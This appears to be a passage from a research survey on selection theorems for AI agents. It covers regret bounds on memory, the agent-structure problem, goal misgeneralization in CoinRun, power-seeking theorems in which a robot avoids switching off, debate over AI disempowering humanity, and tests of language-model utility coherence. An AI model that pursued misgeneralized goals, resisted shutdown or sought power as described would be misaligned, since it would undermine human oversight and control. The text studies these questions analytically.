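For a margin of 0.25, the last factor is 2/3. If the reset works 75% of the time and the robot bets "no" 10% of the time, the robot succeeds 70% of the time instead of 75%, so its regret is 1/15, which is two thirds of 0.1.

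A limit on average regret therefore also limits wrong bets. Suppose the robot's regret averages 0.05 over many histories and tests. The probability of a wrong bet on a test with a margin of at least 0.25, averaged over all the cases, is then at most $0.05 / (2/3) = 0.075$. If half of the cases have such a margin, the robot bets wrongly in at most 15% of that half. If only one case in twenty does, the limit for those cases is 150%, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100% anyway.

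The theorem implies little about tests that are nearly coin flips. With a margin of 0.01, a robot that always makes the wrong bet has a regret of only 0.04. The right answer also needs to vary between tests. If "yes" is certain to be right in 95% of cases and certain to be wrong in the rest, a robot that always answers "yes" has an average regret of 0.05 without knowing anything about machines. Nayebi therefore requires a minimum share of cases where a confident "yes" is the best bet, and a minimum share where a confident "no" is.

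Critics of Richens and colleagues' theorem complained that its goals already amount to questions about transition probabilities. That complaint is stronger here, because these tests are explicitly questions about the future. Nayebi replies that betting is no real restriction, since any agent can commit itself to one of two incompatible plans before it acts. But his 2/3 figure depends on the two plans' chances of success adding up to 1, and with ordinary plans they often don't. If pressing reset works 75% of the time and changing the fuse works 60% of the time, choosing the fuse lowers the chance of success by only a fifth, which is a regret of 0.2. A robot with an average regret of 0.05 could then choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

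### The cost of forgetting

Now suppose the robot might have arrived at the stopped machine in either of two ways. In one, it heard a belt slip a minute earlier, and the reset will work with probability 0.25. In the other, it saw a fuse light blink, and the reset will work with probability 0.75. The machine looks the same in both cases.

A robot whose memory is the same in both cases has to bet "yes" with the same probability $q$ in both. It then bets wrongly with probability $q$ after the slipping belt and $1-q$ after the blinking light. These probabilities average $1/2$ for any $q$, so the robot's average regret over the two cases is $1/2 \cdot 2/3 = 1/3$, and betting at random can't reduce it.

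Nayebi's memory theorem extends this argument to a collection of paired histories that end in the same observation. For a pair and a test drawn at random, let $Q$ be the probability that the agent's memory is the same for both histories and the test calls for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least 0.25. The agent's regret, averaged over the pairs, is then at least $Q/3$. If this average is 0.02, the agent can merge histories in this way in at most 6% of draws.

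The agent could still forget every slipping belt and every blinking light if only 5% of the tests depended on them, so it doesn't necessarily remember the difference in 94% of pairs.

"Memory" here means anything computed from the history through which the past affects the agent's bets, from a one-word note to a complete recording. These bets force the agent to keep track of what it has seen, unlike the goals in Cifuentes' theorem about hidden states, which a robot could pursue by moving at random after its first turn.

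Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove a similar result about actions instead of bets. For example, if two buildings have identical corridors but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must usually have different memories in the two corridors. Because what the agent stores may be partly random, the theorem is about the probability distribution of its memories. They also show that if the memory contains enough information to estimate how well the agent would do at related goals, one can use it to approximately reconstruct how the agent's actions change its immediate surroundings.

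### When bets hide the probabilities

Nayebi proves that bets at even odds are not, in general, enough to work out how likely the robot thinks each outcome is, even if it always makes the best bet.

His counterexample amounts to a machine with a blank display that turns either green or red after the first step and stays that colour whatever anyone does. Suppose the probability of green is 0.6 in one environment and 0.9 in another. Only two sequences of colours can occur, all green and all red. Green is more likely in both environments, so the best bet in both is "yes" if the test's set of observations includes the all-green sequence, and "no" otherwise. A perfect agent therefore answers every possible test the same way in both environments, and we can't use its answers to tell 0.6 from 0.9.

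The solution is to vary the odds, much as Ramsey and Savage did to measure belief. The agent chooses between betting on the test and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. With ten tickets, the chances are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If the display will turn green with probability 0.72, a perfect agent bets on green against the first seven tickets and takes each of the other three. The share of comparisons in which it bets on green, 0.7, is the estimate of that probability.

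If there are $K$ tickets and the agent's average regret is $\bar\delta$, the average squared error of these estimates is at most

$$2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2}.$$

For a perfect agent and ten tickets, the typical error is at most 0.05. With a regret of 0.01, this bound rises to 0.15, and adding tickets cannot bring it below 0.14. For a perfect agent and a single ticket, the bound is 0.5, which we could achieve without the agent by always guessing one half.

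Nayebi also points out that no amount of testing of this kind can reveal whether an agent knows what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose a lamp has two buttons, and each turns it on half of the time. In one design, a hidden coin flip decides whether the lamp will light, whichever button is pressed. In the other, the coin flip decides which button will work. If someone presses the first button and the lamp lights, the second button would also have worked in the first design, but not in the other. An agent can predict perfectly how likely each button is to light the lamp without knowing which design it is dealing with, and therefore without knowing what the other button would have done.

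### Modules and shared representations

Nayebi derives several corollaries from assumptions about how the tests are organized. One assumes that the tests fall into separate blocks, such as questions about fuses and questions about whether an engineer is in the building. An agent with low enough overall regret must then remember what matters for each block. If its regret is 0.02 and each block supplies half of the tests, it can harmfully merge histories in at most 12% of the cases from either block. For a block that supplies only one test in twenty, the limit is above 100%, so the agent may know nothing about that subject.

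He calls this "informational modularity", but the corollary doesn't require separate modules. A robot could record both facts in a single number from 1 to 4, with 1 for "fuse blown, engineer in", 2 for "fuse blown, engineer out", and so on. That number contains everything the robot needs for each block, but no part of the memory is only about fuses.

Another corollary concerns hidden conditions that change the answer to the same question. Pressing the alarm might bring an engineer within five minutes by day but not at night. If the robot can't see a clock or a window, it has to remember which shift it is on whenever the shift would reverse a confident bet. Nayebi compares such memories to moods and bodily drives, which influence an animal's behaviour across many tasks, but says he is making no claim about consciousness. The comparison still goes beyond the corollary, because a robot could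 meet the requirement with a note that it consults only for this one question.

The most striking corollary gives conditions under which two agents must share a representation:

- Both agents have vanishing regret on the same pairs of histories and the same tests.
- Whenever two histories call for different sets of confident bets, some of the tests call for opposite confident bets on them.
- Each agent's memory is minimal, so that it never distinguishes two histories that call for the same confident bets on every test.

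The two memories then sort the histories into the same groups. One robot may write 0 for a slipping belt and 1 for a blown fuse while the other writes 7 and 3, but a dictionary translates between their notes.

A robot's memory determines all its confident bets because its regret is low, and those bets determine its memory because the memory is minimal. This is true of both robots, so each one's memory determines the other's. The proof needs minimality as a separate assumption, since good performance doesn't guarantee it. If the second robot also remembers the colour of every engineer's hat, it bets just as well, but nobody could reconstruct its memory from the first robot's. A selection process might favour small memories if storage used scarce resources, but that would need a separate argument.

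Nayebi suggests that results like this could help explain why artificial networks and brains often develop similar representations when they perform similar tasks. The corollary fits that observation, but it can't explain why two systems would share details that none of their tasks require.

He stresses that what an agent must contain depends on the tasks it has to be good at, so two robots that do equally well in different jobs may have little in common internally. A developer who knows that a model has low regret on a set of tests can draw conclusions about what it knows on the subjects tested, but not about what it knows on other subjects, however good its scores are.

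### The lookup-table objection

These theorems apply equally to a robot that works out its bets and to one that looks them up. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* distinguishes an "agent function", which gives an action for every sequence of observations, from the agent program that implements it. Many programs can implement the same function. The crudest is a table that lists an action for each possible history. If the possible observations and the number of steps are finite, a table can reproduce any behaviour exactly. For an agent that chooses at random, the rows contain probabilities. Such a table can meet all of Nayebi's conditions for the memory theorem, because it has a different row for every history, but it does not represent goals or search for a plan.

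Scott Garrabrant asked in 2019, according to a short history in *Agent structure problem*, whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like architecture. *Selection Theorems* lists the question as open. After Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a theorem, Wentworth (2022) explained in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* what he would accept as an answer. The theorem would show that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small set of states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process.

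Wentworth does not accept proofs that a system merely *behaves* as if it had these components, and he names coherence theorems and the good regulator theorem as examples. He also excludes environments with no hidden state. Richens and colleagues' theorem about goals would meet neither requirement. Nayebi allows hidden states but defines memory by its effect on the agent's bets, so his theorems would presumably fail the first requirement too.

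*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) looks for premises that would exclude a lookup table. It defines agent structure as a world model, a planning module and a representation of the agent's values. The idea is to run every possible policy in every environment of a large class, discard those that perform badly, and ask what the rest have in common.

One proposed premise is a limit on the length of the policy's description. A robot that can make one of two observations at each of 100 steps would need a lookup table with about $10^{30}$ rows for the last step alone. Any program that behaves the same way and fits on a real computer has to exploit some pattern in the table, and the hope is that for good policies the pattern involves modelling and planning. The limit can't be too strict, because no ten-line program will do well at anything complicated. The essay therefore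 sets it no lower than the length of some policy that is an agent.

The essay also considers requiring good performance in a wider class of environments. A table that works in the original environments may lack rows for the new ones, while a planner may handle situations it wasn't prepared for. But for any finite set of environments and any fixed running time, a larger table could include the missing rows, so this premise can't rule out tables without the limit on length.

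The essay's example shows that even the two together aren't enough. A robot that always keeps to the left-hand wall will get out of any maze without loops. The rule takes one line to state and works in infinitely many mazes, but the robot has no map and never plans a route. The environments therefore have to differ in more than their layout, and it isn't clear how much more. One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's essay suggested that the system should have to overcome powerful opposition, like a thermostat that keeps a room at the right temperature while a hostile civilization tries to cool it.

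Ideally, a theorem would let us calculate a minimum degree of agent structure from a program's length, running time and performance, and this minimum would approach the maximum as the requirements became stricter. Nobody has yet defined a degree of agent structure. The essay calls its proposal a "loose formalism" that falls short of a conjecture, and says that some policies might perform perfectly in the limit with no agent structure at all. It doesn't prove that any of these premises is sufficient, alone or in combination. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists a talk by Winter Cross called "Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured", but a policy can have non-trivial structure without goals or a search for plans.

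Another reply to the objection is that somebody had to fill in the table, and perhaps only a planner could have done it so well. On this view, the agent is whatever produced the table. In the discussion of Wentworth's essay, Alex Flint gave the example of a script that waits for 24 hours and then uses a security flaw to take over computers across the internet. The computer running the script doesn't plan anything, though the programmer did. Adam Jermyn replied that the script stops working as soon as someone fixes the flaw, so it doesn't steer the world *robustly*. Both were less sure about natural selection, which adapts to obstacles over many generations. Its "model" of the world would have to be spread across the DNA of whole populations.

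### Separate parts and planning

Even a system that models the world and plans need not have a separate part for each. Wentworth requires two subsystems, a search process and a world model. The search process takes in a problem from a fairly wide range and returns a plan. The world model takes in observations and answers queries from the search process. Apart from random noise, each may interact with the rest of the system only through these inputs and outputs.

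Flint described a program that plans without separating modelling from planning. It starts with a rough plan, then repeatedly draws some possible models of the world at random, scores each by the standard an ordinary modelling process would use, and adjusts the plan slightly to do better in each model, giving more weight to models with higher scores. Flint argued that this converges to the plan one would get by working out the probabilities of the models first and planning afterwards. Yet the program's memory never contains a best model or a set of probabilities for the different models.

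One reader asked whether scoring the models is itself a separate kind of modelling. Scoring is a separate step, but it leaves no lasting model that an engineer could find and read. The program is also short, so a limit on length wouldn't exclude it. Flint accepted that the program would generally need more computation than a version that separates modelling from planning, and thought it would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient version has to separate them. If such a proof exists, a limit on computing time might be a more useful premise than a limit on length.

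Conversely, an agent can have a distinct world model and not plan with it. The maintenance robot might keep an accurate record of how often repairs succeed in a separate file, solely for the engineers to view, and choose its actions by looking them up in a table. Finding the model in its memory would not tell us how the robot makes decisions.

We could test this by changing the record. Suppose we replace a success rate of 0.7 with 0.2, and the robot starts looking for engineers in many situations where it would have attempted repairs before, including some that are new to it. That would be good evidence that it works out its plans from the number. If nothing changes, it probably doesn't use that copy of the number. A pure table has no such number, so to get the same effect we would have to rewrite every row in which repairs matter.

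This experiment requires access to the robot's memory, whereas the theorems require only its choices. Levine points out that without further assumptions, we can't infer both an agent's model and its goal from its choices, because many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. A robot that always goes to the left-hand room may want to find an engineer and believe one is there. Or it may instead want to avoid engineers and believe they are all on the right.

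## Which goals training produces

The theorems about world models and memory don't determine what an agent pursues, because in all of them the goal is an input. Somebody else chooses the maintenance robot's goals or bets. A robot that does well at all of them must know a lot about repairs, but left to itself it could repair machines, break them or do nothing.

Suppose a developer rewards a robot each time it brings a parcel to the front desk. A selection theorem about the robot's goals would have to show that this training probably gives it a lasting goal, not just a collection of habits that end at the desk. The theorem would also have to identify the goal, which might be delivering parcels, reaching the desk or being near the receptionist, and show that the robot keeps it in buildings it has never seen.

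### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that training can leave the goal undetermined. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left-hand end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin, which was at the right-hand end of every training level. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still played competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

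A reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end are the same on every training level, so the agent couldn't tell from its rewards which of the two it was getting. What it learned must have depended on something else, such as which goal was easier for its network to learn. Even "run to the right" is a guess about the goal, because the agent might have been heading for the wall. Further experiments by Langosco and colleagues favoured running to the right.

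The agent's score alone would have been misleading evidence that it wanted the coin. In a later repetition of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent, included to show how often a player picks up the coin in passing, got it in 55.50%.

A developer who anticipates the ambiguity can often remove it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in the level.

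*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that an agent can earn near-optimal average reward while pursuing the wrong goal if the levels that distinguish it from the right goal are rare enough. Suppose the coin lies somewhere unusual in one training level out of 1,000, and an agent that always runs right gets nothing on those levels. It still earns 99.9% of the possible reward, so a developer who stops training at 99% may end up with this agent. The paper also proves that the problem goes away if training instead minimizes the agent's regret on whichever levels it handles worst, because its failures on the rare levels then count in full.

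These results come closer to a selection theorem about goals than the structural theorems do, since they relate a training criterion to what the agent pursues. The first shows only that the wrong goal can survive, not how likely it is to. The second holds only if the training process meets its criterion. In the paper's experiments, the available methods reduced the problem but still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal.

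### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers usually train modern AI systems in several stages. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how earlier stages affect the final goal. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes, such as a red cross, in mazes. Some agents trained on one object, and others switched to a second object partway through. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

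Although these agents had never had to choose between objects, their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a rating like a chess player's. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the ratings correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. The experiment tests whether a utility function can represent the agents' choices. It also provides evidence about selection, because the researchers controlled the training.

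To explain the ratings, they treat an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until the total reaches a target $T$. If $w$ lists the current feature values and $\phi$ has a 1 for each feature of the object and a 0 for every other feature, then in the simplest case, where all features are equally easy to learn, the new values are

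$$w' = w + \frac{T - \phi\cdot w}{\phi\cdot\phi}\,\phi.$$

Let $T = 3$, and start with all values at zero. Training on a red cross makes "red" and "cross" worth 1.5 each. If training then switches to a black cross, "cross" already supplies 1.5 of the 3 points, so "black" and "cross" gain 0.75 each. The black cross is now worth 3, but the red cross is worth $1.5 + 2.25 = 3.75$. The agent therefore prefers the red cross, even though it was trained more recently on the black one.

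The real agents showed the same three effects. The values of features from the first stage persisted, features that appeared in both stages became more valuable, and features new in the second stage gained less than they otherwise would have. Brown and Young's full model also lets some features be easier to learn than others. When fitted only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order seems to explain fairly little of the difference between agents.

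Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour. Colour had more influence in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, where an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Either result would be hard to predict without knowing the details of the network and the images. Brown and Young used a single kind of network and a single training algorithm, and trained each agent only once, so their formula may not apply to other systems.

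Language models can also keep preferences from earlier training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on answers to survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually disagreed, and varied the proportion of answers from each group. On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance, so a 70% majority in the training data would become a larger majority in the model's answers.

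Liu and colleagues then tried to remove these preferences with further training. Training the model to imitate a balanced set of answers worked, whatever its starting point. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model to make a chosen answer more likely than a rejected one, changed the model's preferences little unless most of the new answers came from the opposing group. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning failed to restore the balance, whatever the mixture of answers.

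The paper's explanation for another of its results may help here. Its reinforcement learning method compares the rewards of several answers sampled from the model. If the model nearly always gives the same answer, there is little to compare and the training has little effect, just as evolution cannot select a better variant that never appears. A strong preference can therefore survive this kind of training even if the model does nothing to protect it.

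### Counting reward functions

Perhaps we can predict that an agent will seek power without knowing which goal it has. Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that power is useful for a wide variety of goals, so a wide variety of agents will seek it. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* discusses several attempts to turn this idea into mathematics. The best known is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021).

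Suppose the maintenance robot is at a junction where it can turn left and switch itself off for good, or turn right and go to any of three rooms and stay there. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3 to these four final states. Turning left is optimal only in the 6 that give "off" the highest reward. In each of these 6, swapping the reward for "off" with the reward for one of the rooms makes that room the best final state, and these swaps produce the other 18 assignments. The same argument works for any four different numbers, so staying on is optimal for most reward functions.

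Turner and colleagues prove that optimal policies tend to keep options open in any Markov decision process with certain symmetries.

The 3/4 in the example is a proportion of reward functions. It would also be the probability that a trained robot stays on if developers picked reward functions at random, training always found the best policy, and the robot pursued its reward in new situations. None of these conditions generally holds. A developer who wants the robot to switch off at the end of its shift will deliberately choose one of the 6 orders, and the CoinRun agent pursued something other than its reward.

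The proportion also depends on how we describe the final states. If we count being off with the arm raised, lowered or folded as separate states, there are three off states and three rooms, and the proportion falls to one half.

Turner and Tadepalli extend the result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, because trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. They consider decision-makers that are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing a parameter, such as the reward function, changes which outcome they bring about. For example, a robot that always goes to the state with the *lowest* reward also stays on in 18 of the 24 orders. They prove that every decision rule based only on the expected utilities of outcomes is retargetable.

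This removes the assumption of optimality, but the result is still a count over parameters that somebody chooses. Whether a training process is retargetable is also a factual question. If Langosco and colleagues had rewarded their agent for reaching the end of the level instead of the coin, its training would have been identical and produced the same agent. Changing the reward on those levels could not have redirected the agent from one goal to the other.

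*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that Turner and colleagues' theorems don't show that AI systems are likely to try to disempower humanity. In the theorems, an agent has more power when it is better able to achieve its goals. A robot that charges its battery gains this kind of power without taking any from people. Concluding that an agent would disempower humanity takes a separate argument that its goals require it.

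In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) argues that the claim that they will contains some truth but may not help much with prediction. We often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power unless we know what it wants. For example, the key to a workshop might be more useful than a large budget to a robot that wants to repair machines, but useless to one that wants to fund a museum. Tarsney thinks the claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. This seems right, because an agent that controls almost everything is well placed to achieve its goal, whatever that goal is.

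One can also use this kind of counting to examine a particular policy. Every policy maximizes some reward function, so a perfect fit isn't informative. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask instead how a policy $\pi$ is more likely to have arisen:

$$G(\pi) = \frac{P(\pi \mid \text{draw a reward function at random, then find a near-optimal policy})}{P(\pi \mid \text{draw a policy at random})}.$$

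The tests used small random environments with ten states and four actions. The best clue to whether a policy was optimal or random was how often it stayed in the same state, which optimal policies did less. Like Turner's theorems, the measure depends on how one samples the reward functions.

### Choices between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' preferences fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. Each model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers repeated each question with the options in both orders and used the answers to estimate how likely the model was to choose each option.

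They then gave each outcome an average utility $m$ and a variance $v$. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, they divided the difference in average utility by its standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}.$$

The predicted probability of choosing $x$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, then $z$ is 1 and the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

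This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The probability of finding a cycle among three outcomes fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% for a model choosing at random between each pair. The values that larger models placed on lotteries were also closer to the average utility of the prizes.

These are tests of representability. Nobody offered the models trades, so the study doesn't show whether they would avoid a loss. Mazeika and colleagues treat greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model that must answer "A" or "B" can't report a preferential gap. The trend with model size doesn't test selection either, because the large and small models also differed in other ways, and nobody trained them to see what would make preferences more consistent.

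*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that a utility function can always be fitted to a language model's one-word choice from a single menu. The model gives each possible next word a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Economists use the same formula to model people who maximize a utility with some randomness, so the model's scores for the options always look like utilities. A test of whether a model maximizes a utility is therefore informative only if it compares choices from different menus. On such tests, every model preferred more of a good to less, and transitivity was high.

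Models can pass these tests and still respond to features that shouldn't matter. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a voting problem in two logically equivalent wordings. Option B received 4.3% of the answers with one wording and 68.8% with the other. A utility function could fit both sets of answers only if the two wordings counted as different outcomes.

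Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether the preferences extend to improved options. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, wrote three worse and three better versions of each, and compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes. If a model prefers outcome A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. A series of seven comparisons passes the test if the model never becomes less likely to choose A as A improves.

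On average, models passed 59.5% of the time. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, which is no longer the company's newest, didn't rise steadily with size:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting a model reason before it answered helped all three, and it usually helped other models too, but GLM-4.5 fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

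This test is very strict because each series has six steps, and even a small drop in the probability of choosing A at any step fails the series. If each step independently had an 8% chance of a drop, a model would pass only about 61% of the time. A model can also pass without choosing sensibly. One that rejected every version of A would pass, since its probability of choosing A would never fall. Claude Opus 4.6 got the highest score, 80.1%, and its choices changed unusually little as the options improved.

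These results are compatible with Mazeika and colleagues' finding that a utility function predicts most choices. They are harder to reconcile with the view that the models have a settled ranking, because the models chose the better version of A about 97% of the time when Ajayi and colleagues asked them to compare two versions directly. A model that prefers A to B, B to an improved A, and the improved A to A has circular preferences. A trader might be able to exploit these preferences, but the experiment didn't test that.

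Older evidence on whether newer models are more consistent than their predecessors is also mixed. In *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), GPT-4o made consistent trade-offs in all six categories of the experiment, while its more capable successor GPT-5 did so in only three.

### Whether the preferences motivate anything

A preference that shows up only in a questionnaire wouldn't be much of a goal. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when answering open-ended questions. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran a harder test in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices, and the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate from Chinese, telling them that a sponsor would fund a certain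 outcome if their work won a competition. Sometimes the model ranked that outcome high, and sometimes low.

Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt stressed the importance of doing well, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models were able to write better. The sponsor also affected the models' work, which was worse when it would fund something harmful.

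The same utility function therefore described the models' choices but not how hard they worked. A model may care about the outcomes but not believe that the sponsor exists, though the effect of harmful outcomes counts somewhat against this. The result is a reason not to infer hidden goals from questionnaires alone.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

In 2023, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein conjectured that more intelligent agents behave *less* coherently. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) describes the question as still in dispute. Sohl-Dickstein and others tested a version of it in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026). They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into two parts:

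$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

If the right answer is C and a model always outputs B, its error is all bias. If its answers vary between attempts, some of the error is variance. An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 means its mistakes have no consistent direction.

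Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Because models might simply reason longer about hard questions, the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still more incoherent, although about as accurate. Yet raising the limit on reasoning usually reduced incoherence slightly. Long reasoning may therefore be partly a sign that an attempt has gone wrong rather than the cause.

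The results for model size were mixed. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As size increased, error-incoherence fell on easy questions and stayed the same or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models of different sizes to imitate a program that minimizes a mathematical function. Both kinds of error fell with size, but bias fell faster.

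Error-incoherence can rise even when a model becomes less erratic. For example, if squared bias falls from 8 to 2 and variance falls from 2 to 1, error-incoherence rises from 20% to 33%.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This goes somewhat beyond their evidence. They measured errors on tasks with known right answers, which doesn't test whether a utility function fits a model's preferences or whether the model avoids losses. Inconsistent errors are also compatible with a consistent goal, since a student who badly wants to pass an exam may still guess differently each time. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that what their models' training rewarded probably didn't differ seriously from what the tasks required, and that bias could dominate where the two do differ. The CoinRun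 agent ran past the coin in level after level, so its error would have been mostly bias.

### Training for consistency

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that larger models are more coherent and that developers increasingly train for coherence directly, for example by teaching models to behave the same way when two prompts differ only in an irrelevant detail. It also reports that current models' characters still drift during long conversations.

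The usual way of training models on human judgements may have a similar effect. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the standard method assumes that people's preferences between answers come from a single underlying score, and it rewards the model according to an estimate of that score. A ranking by score can't be circular, even if those people's preferences are. This would be only an indirect reason to expect selection for transitive choices, because the scores apply to answers, while Mazeika and colleagues asked about states of the world.

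Some newer training methods allow for circular preferences instead of assuming transitivity, and models trained with them could help test this explanation. If their choices contained more cycles than those of otherwise similar models, the standard training method would probably be partly responsible for consistency. The survey found no study that had applied the standard economic tests for consistent choice to models trained with the newer methods.
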